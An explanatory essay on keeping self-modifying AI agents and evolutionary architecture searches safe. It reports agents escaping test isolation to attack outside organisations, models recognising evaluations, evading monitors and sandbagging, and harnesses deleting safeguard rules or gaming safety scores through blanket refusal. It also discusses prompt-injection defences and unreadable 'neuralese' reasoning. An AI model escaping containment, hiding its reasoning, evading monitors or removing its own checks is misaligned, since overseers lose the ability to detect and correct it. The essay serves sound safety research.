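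Safeguards have to lie outside the code that the agent is allowed to edit. Lin and colleagues argue that once a permission check or an isolation boundary is part of the editable program, the search can optimise it like any other part. If the check slows the agent down, removing it raises the score. In their case study of an open-source agent framework, the built-in security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that used the framework's own updating process. Zhang and colleagues did not let their hyperagents change how the outer procedure selected and evaluated them, and say this made the experiments safer and more stable. For future systems, they suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

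Neither team claims that these measures will be enough for more capable systems. Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine was safe partly because the language models available at the time were limited. In the later paper, they warn that such safeguards may become "strained or infeasible" and that systems might change faster than people can audit them.

### Tests that reached outside systems

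In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes the attack as autonomous. METR, which investigated it, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

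Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. According to the Anadolu Agency, Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and one model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

Neither case was reported as an evolutionary search, since the agents were taking tests rather than producing successors. But both show that isolation can fail without anyone noticing at once, so developers should test the container before they rely on it. An evolutionary search would make such a failure worse in one respect, because if an agent that got out learned something that raised its score, selection would favour its descendants.

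In August, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work with its new Astra models. It kept many training runs and evaluations paused until they could move to environments that met the new standard.

Simulation can let testers observe serious misbehaviour without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would attack targets outside the scope of their task, in an environment where every tool call was simulated and no real network was accessible. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

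### What a clean record allows

GPT-5.5, an older model still, completed no attacks in the same AISI tests, but on a smaller set of runs. How reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. If a system does something harmful with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record satisfies

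$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 300 runs without a harmful act are still consistent with a rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, 100,000 runs in deployment would produce 1,000 harmful acts. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs aren't enough to establish that. To lower the upper limit from 1,000 acts to one, the developer would need 300,000 clean runs. For GPT-5.5, 50 clean runs would have been consistent with a rate as high as about 6%, close to the one measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

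The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a developer runs an agent ten times on each of 30 tasks, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the task. The 300 runs then provide only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when a search has tested many candidates. If each of 80 candidates has a true rate of 1% harmful acts per run, each has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without one, so about four of them will pass by luck. If the search adopts one of those four, the chosen candidate is no safer than the ones it rejected. Testing the chosen candidate on a fresh set of runs removes the advantage it gained from selection, as it does with ordinary scores.

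### Safety lost during self-improvement

A developer can sometimes save effort by counting the parent's clean runs towards the child's. A network morphism leaves every output unchanged, so all evidence about the parent applies to the child until further training begins. Most edits don't guarantee unchanged outputs. For example, if an edit gives an agent a memory that lasts between tasks, the parent's 300 runs were all done without that memory, so they don't test how remembered experiences affect the agent's behaviour.

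Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how much less safe agents become as they improve themselves. The experiment closest to architecture search used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows (the sequence in which an agent calls its language model and combines the replies). Starting from a workflow with a single call, AFlow spent 20 rounds improving results on ordinary programming problems. Before and after the search, Shao and colleagues asked the agent to write harmful software. The agent refused 36.3% of these requests before the search and 5.6% afterwards, while the share it successfully carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

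The model's weights did not change. The evolved workflow made three independent attempts at each task and combined them, which is a common way to improve accuracy. But the combining step favoured detailed solutions, so when one attempt printed a message in place of a harmful action and another carried out the action in full, it picked the second. A reviewer checking the new workflow for anything dangerous would probably have approved it.

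This result comes from a single evolved workflow with one language model, and that agent was already not very safe. A second experiment started with a much safer agent. This coding agent, built on a version of Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion weights, refused 99.4% of harmful requests. It then worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised its experience as written strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%. The attack success rate rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still didn't produce working harmful code.

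An agent can also become unsafe suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Nobody had edited the agent's code between those rounds, and a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning.

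The remedies helped only in part:

| What changed | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Refusals with remedy (%) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 | Telling the combining step to consider safety |
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 | Telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules |

Training on self-generated data had a similar effect. Every model Shao and colleagues tested gradually became less safe, even though in some cases the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. These experiments used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may lose less safety. But the results are good evidence that a system's safety has to be measured again after it changes, even when the change is unrelated to safety.

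### Systems that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, clean runs are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and never does anything harmful in those. Then only 60 of 300 clean runs show how it acts when it believes the task is real, and the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 1% to 5%.

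Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be under evaluation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models voiced this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 4.6% to 23.5%. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, and a voiced suspicion doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour. The count also misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

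The systems most relevant to self-improvement may be getting better at recognising when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects that, without a change of course, later versions will always know when they are being tested. Even a partial trend in that direction would make a clean test result weaker evidence that a system is safe.

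### Architecture and readable reasoning

If tests can't settle whether a system is safe, developers can try to inspect how it reaches its decisions. In a language model, the easiest thing to inspect is the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. An automated monitor can read this text and flag plans to cheat or do damage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the Transformer makes such monitoring possible, and why another architecture might not.

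In a Transformer, information about a token moves up through the layers, and a result computed in a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. A problem that needs 800 steps in sequence takes at least ten passes, so the model has to write out intermediate results as text at least nine times.

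Models have to write out their reasoning only when the chain of reasoning is long. They often write it out on easier tasks too, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text is complete or honest, because even on a hard problem a model might write only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its layers.

A looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs a block of layers several times before writing each token, which removes much of the need for intermediate text. If 40 of the 80 layers run ten times and the other 40 once, a single pass has 440 steps. The 800-step problem now takes two passes and only one handover through text. Everything else stays in lists of numbers, sometimes called "neuralese", that people cannot read directly.

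The change can add no weights, and Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. A search that minimises error and computation would therefore tend to favour the change, and nothing would count against it unless someone had also made readable reasoning an objective or a constraint.

OpenAI reportedly used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the method lets the model think for longer before it writes each token of its reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if the reports were true. Other critics worried less about Astra itself than about competitors adopting the method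 and taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra confirms that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. In a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.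 Astra therefore looks better behaved on most tests but is harder to check, and a lower number of flags is less informative when the monitor has less to read.

Astra also shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented leading models' low control over their reasoning as reassuring. Financial Express reports that, six months later, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for a version of GPT-5.5.

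It is uncertain how much of this comes from architecture. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without text, but so does getting better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. These results support Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder anyway, but they also support the critics, because an architecture that reduces the need for text adds to the other causes.

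Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor catch violations. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records this involved or why the monitor did worse. A plausible explanation may have made a bad action look acceptable. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought, and it is looking into monitoring the numbers inside the network.

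### What to require before adoption

One approach is to test in stages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and keep the ability to revert. After sandbox testing, a developer could try a new design on low-risk work under supervision and then release it for wider use, returning automatically to the previous version if anything goes wrong. This suits evolutionary search, which produces far too many candidates for people to write a detailed argument about each. It also relies on observed behaviour rather than a theory of how the system should behave. But it works only if harm is small, visible and reversible when it first appears. Testing does not guarantee this, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time.

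*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a company would have to explain, before building a system, why it is safe enough. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a version of this for its most advanced models, with a written case before the training run.

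A safety case for an agent might rest on three claims: that the agent can't carry out a serious attack without long reasoning, that long reasoning has to appear in its text, and that a monitor will catch an attack planned there. Each claim needs its own evidence. A safety case is more useful than a test score when the architecture changes. Looping some layers, for example, weakens the first two claims, so the case fails and someone has to write a new one, even if the looped model passes every test its parent passed.

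*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that robust safety cases of this kind will require significant technical advances. Developers would have to preserve readable reasoning during training, or train a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. They would also have to measure which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as central to OpenAI's safety cases, but their results indicate that it will decline as models become more intelligent.

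Another weakness is that the developer usually writes the case and also wants to use the system, so it matters whether critics can challenge the case. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about the legibility of its models' reasoning. The company says that they mishandled sensitive information and that their concerns played no part in the decision. The researchers dispute this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Outside review would help. Korbak and colleagues, who include Pachocki and all three researchers, had asked developers to evaluate monitorability, publish the results and document any decision to adopt an architecture that reduces it. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers file such reports with the European Union's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

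The two approaches are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the change. Staged tests with rollback are probably enough for a harness edit that keeps the same model and stays inside a well-tested container. A written case should come first when the test itself could do harm, or when the new design removes a means of inspection that later tests rely on. One case could cover a whole search by stating which parts the candidates may change and why no change to those parts can defeat the safeguards. Any candidate outside those limits, such as one that loops the model's layers, would need a new argument before anyone ran it.

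## Safety as one of the search's objectives

Containers, clean test runs and safety cases all apply to candidates that a search has already produced. A search could also use safety, along with accuracy and speed, to select which candidates to build on. Whether this makes self-modification safer depends on how the selection accounts for safety and how well safety can be measured.

### A weight, an axis or a limit

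Suppose a search has produced three coding agents, and its tests count how often each one does something forbidden, such as deleting files unrelated to its task.

| Agent | Tasks solved (%) | Runs with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 1 |
| Q | 80 | 2 |
| R | 90 | 6 |

Safety can be a weighted term in a single score. With a weight of 2, each percentage point of violations subtracts two points from the percentage of tasks solved. P then scores 68, Q 76 and R 78, so the search selects R. Q wins if the weight is between 2.5 and 10, and P wins above 10. But a weight doesn't cap violations, because solving more tasks can offset them. With a weight of 3, Q beats R by 74 to 72, but a later agent that solved every task with 8% violations would score 76 and replace Q.

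The search can instead treat safety as an axis of the Pareto front. None of the three agents dominates another, so the search keeps them all and leaves the choice to a person. The search can also treat safety as a limit that every candidate must meet. With a limit of 2%, it rejects R and selects Q, but ignores P's lower rate. A search can also do both, applying the limit first and then keeping the Pareto front of the remaining candidates, here P and Q.

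All three methods rely on measured violation rates, which are hard to estimate when violations are rare. Suppose each agent attempts 100 tests, and Q commits two violations and R commits six. Even if the agents were equally safe, eight violations would split at least this unevenly about 28% of the time. Detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 6% with 80% power takes about 370 tests per agent.

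The limit is unreliable for the same reason. With 100 tests, an agent with a true rate of 2% has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit, and one with a true rate of 6% has about a 6% chance of passing. If a search produces 40 agents like R, about two will pass, and because they solve more tasks than Q, the search will select one of them.

### The methods compared on coding agents

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules by evolving harnesses for agents that write software. It measures how often the agent's code worked and how often it withstood a known attack, so "security" here describes the code, not the agent's own conduct. The table gives averages over three runs on 30 tasks.

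| Rule for accepting a new harness | Code works (%) | Code is secure (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Working code only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Limit on security | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Separate axes | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The version with separate axes keeps several harnesses, each for a different balance between the two goals. It scores each harness by the larger of its two weighted shortfalls from the best known values, so improving the goal with the smaller shortfall does not change the score. Yu and colleagues attribute the limit's poor result to its giving no credit for security beyond the required level, so that result depends on where they set the limit.

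The same 30 tasks guided the evolution, and 76.7% and 70.0% differ by only two tasks. On new tasks with unfamiliar kinds of fault, the full method's gain in security shrank from 36.6 to 20.0 points. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that combined both goals in one score gained 20.0 points on the tasks used in the search and nothing on the new ones. The two systems differ in more than their treatment of security, but both results show that a measured safety gain can be partly specific to the tasks that guided the search.

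### AgentBreeder

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolves harnesses that coordinate several calls to a language model, and scores them on both capability and safety. The search starts from seven hand-designed harnesses. In each generation, a language model writes ten new ones, either by changing one parent or by combining two. The software converts each harness's name and code into 12 numbers, groups similar harnesses and finds the Pareto front within each group, so an unusual design competes only with similar ones. It then draws parents at random from these fronts.

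To measure safety, Rosser and Foerster gave each harness prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and a language model judged the answers against a list of principles. They measured capability with one of three tests: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) or GPQA (difficult science questions). A separate set of questions measured helpfulness. For each capability test, the table shows the harness they selected after 20 generations and its scores on questions the search had not used.

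| Capability test | Best starting harness's capability | Evolved harness's capability | Evolved harness's safety | Evolved harness's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The safest starting harness scored 40.8 on safety. Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4%, the mean of relative increases of 111%, 107% and 21% over that score. They also say that capability stayed the same or improved, but on DROP it fell to 62.0, close to the 61.4 of the worst starting harness. Another harness from the same run scored 79.0 on DROP but only 46.4 on safety. Keeping both harnesses on the Pareto front made this trade-off between safety and capability visible.

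When Rosser and Foerster selected on capability alone, safety scores rose only modestly. In Shao and colleagues' AFlow experiment, however, a search for better programming performance made the agent much less safe. A search that ignores safety evidently doesn't always reduce it, but does nothing to prevent a reduction.

Rosser and Foerster also reversed the objective, rewarding harmful replies for ten generations. The most harmful evolved harness scored 81.6% on harm, against 76.8% for the most harmful starting one, and the 95% intervals overlap. They conclude that unsafe harnesses are easier to find than safe ones, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that. The safety measurements may also be less stable than their intervals suggest. One starting harness scored 18.0% on safety in the main experiment, but its harm score in the reversed experiment implies a safety score of 53.6%.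 The experiment does show how little has to change to turn a search for safe designs into a search for unsafe ones. Rosser and Foerster suggest that laboratories use the reversed search to look for weaknesses in new models.

### Evolving defences against hidden instructions

More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, set a minimum for usefulness and used the search to reduce risk. They evolved harnesses to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A candidate that does too little useful work compared with the starting harness can't become a parent.

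The search chooses parents from the Pareto front of the remaining candidates, but allows for uncertainty in the measured rates. If an event occurred $s$ times in $n$ tests, the software replaces the measured rate with a random draw

$$\tilde{p} \sim \text{Beta}(s+1,\; n-s+1)$$

from a distribution that lies close to $s/n$ and narrows as $n$ grows. It then computes the front from the draws. For Q and R with 100 tests each, R's drawn violation rate would be the lower one in roughly one draw out of 12. The search therefore doesn't treat a difference of four violations as settled.

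A second search evolves new attacks against the best harnesses. It keeps an attack only if the attacker's goal succeeds and the user's task still gets done, and the harnesses' performance against these attacks becomes a further objective. On 560 test cases with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 50.4% to 3.0%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 36.1% to 39.1%. In the same tests, a hand-designed defence called CaMeL blocked every attack but completed none of the tasks, so a usefulness limit would exclude it. The gains were smaller on a broader safety benchmark, where unsafe outcomes fell from 82.6% to 62.0% and helpfulness dropped from 54.8% to 48.3%.

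### Searching for robust image networks

Researchers can score safety more directly in image classification. An adversarial input is an image altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. The main defence, adversarial training, includes such images in the training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained all 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 designs this way, so they knew the best result a search could reach. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 searches of 150 designs each. The searches selected designs for their accuracy under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

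| Method | Normal images (%) | Images under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 77.1 | 47.1 |
| Aging evolution | 78.9 | 47.8 |
| Local search (small changes to a good design) | 79.4 | 48.1 |
| Most robust design in the table | 79.4 | 48.2 |

When aging evolution selected for normal accuracy instead of robustness, the resulting networks still reached 47.6% accuracy under attack, only 0.2 points lower than when it selected for robustness. After adversarial training, ranking networks by normal accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.985, compared with 0.32 after ordinary training. A separate safety objective adds little when safety already rises with the main goal, as it did here because of adversarial training.

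The record for robustness belongs to a network designed by hand, not one found by architecture search. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust networks from a public leaderboard. The most robust on CIFAR-10, a very large version of WideResNet, reaches 75.28% accuracy under attacks of the same size and 93.6% on normal images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network. Size seems to help in general. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. They nevertheless consider architecture, data quality and the training objective more important than scale.

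### Safeguards that no score rewards

The main argument for making safety an objective is that selection preserves only what affects the score. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, whose rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% as it evolved.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) stud/ies how safeguards disappear. In one of its environments, an agent's notes contained login details for several users, and four written rules discouraged it from using the wrong ones. A loop repeatedly proposed deleting a rule, and an acceptance test compared the old and new harnesses on 40 tasks. When the test accepted any increase in solved tasks, five of six runs ended with misuse above the 5% threshold. Requiring a statistically significant increase prevented this in all six runs, because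 the deletions brought no real benefit.

In the other environment, following the rules used up steps that the agent needed for its tasks. Deleting them truly raised its score, so seven of 12 runs lost their protection even with the significance test. More accurate testing made this worse. When one rule lowered task success by 15 points, all six harnesses kept their protection with batches of 20 tasks but lost it with batches of 40, because the test can detect smaller gains in larger batches.

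Measuring harm as well closes only part of the gap. If two rules each prevent the same misuse, deleting one causes no misuse for a test to find. One loop that checked for harm accepted three deletions, and its final harness misused login details in 2.5% of runs, but in 57.5% with a weaker language model. In tests by So and colleagues, the overlapping protection survived when the loop was barred from editing safety text, or when every candidate was tested with each remaining safeguard removed in turn. Most of their loops proposed only deletions, so the results show what acceptance tests let through, not how often an agent would try to delete a safeguard.

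### When the safety score becomes a target

Candidates can also game a safety score. Rosser and Foerster found that some harnesses raised theirs by refusing every question outside their field. The harness with the highest safety score, 95.2%, scored 49.6% on helpfulness, whereas all the starting harnesses scored above 85%. They excluded such harnesses from the table above. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that disabled its detector of false reports is a similar case.

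Making safety an objective can preserve useless designs as well as tables of stored answers. An agent that refuses everything commits no violations, so it stays on the Pareto front until the search finds an agent that solves some tasks without violations.

Other properties, such as whether people can understand an evolved program well enough to correct it, have no standard test, so a search can sacrifice them without any objective getting worse. A front also leaves the final choice open. It shows that R scores ten points higher than Q on solved tasks but has three times as many violations, and a company in a hurry may still choose R. *MOAE* (2026) separates the search from the choice of what to deploy, which could let a company commit to a limit on violations before it sees how many tasks R solves.

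### Tests that can only reject

Developers can reduce gaming of safety tests by keeping some of them out of the search. The search uses the other tests to choose parents, and a finished candidate then has to pass the held-out ones. The held-out tests should only be used to reject candidates, because using them to rank candidates would make them another target for the search.

Rejecting a candidate still reveals some information about the held-out tests. A team that tries another candidate after each failure is selecting on those tests, though more slowly, and an unsafe candidate may eventually pass by luck. The team therefore has to limit its attempts or write new tests, which is harder when a system never stops modifying itself. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for such a system. The chances of accepting an unsafe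 change must have a finite sum, while the chances of accepting a good one must add up to infinity. A constant 5% error rate breaks the first condition. The paper proves that the two conditions are incompatible in some settings and gives methods that satisfy both in others.

Held-out tests also need to be of a different type from those used in the search. The 95.2% safety score came from questions that were new to the search but of the same type, and it didn't reveal the refusals that the helpfulness test exposed. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem with their hyperagents, where hiding the final test tasks prevented leaks but did not stop agents from gaming the scores used in the search.

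When a system is rejected, the method in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) returns to an earlier version that passes the current checks, and pauses if none does. The paper also points out that a correct final program doesn't establish that the versions before it ran safely. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which introduced SICA, suggests running safety evaluations on each agent before it produces the next one. Using the held-out tests for this would soon make them unreliable as an independent check. A developer could instead use the search's own safety tests as a constraint in every generation, and save the held-out tests for the few versions it intends to deploy.
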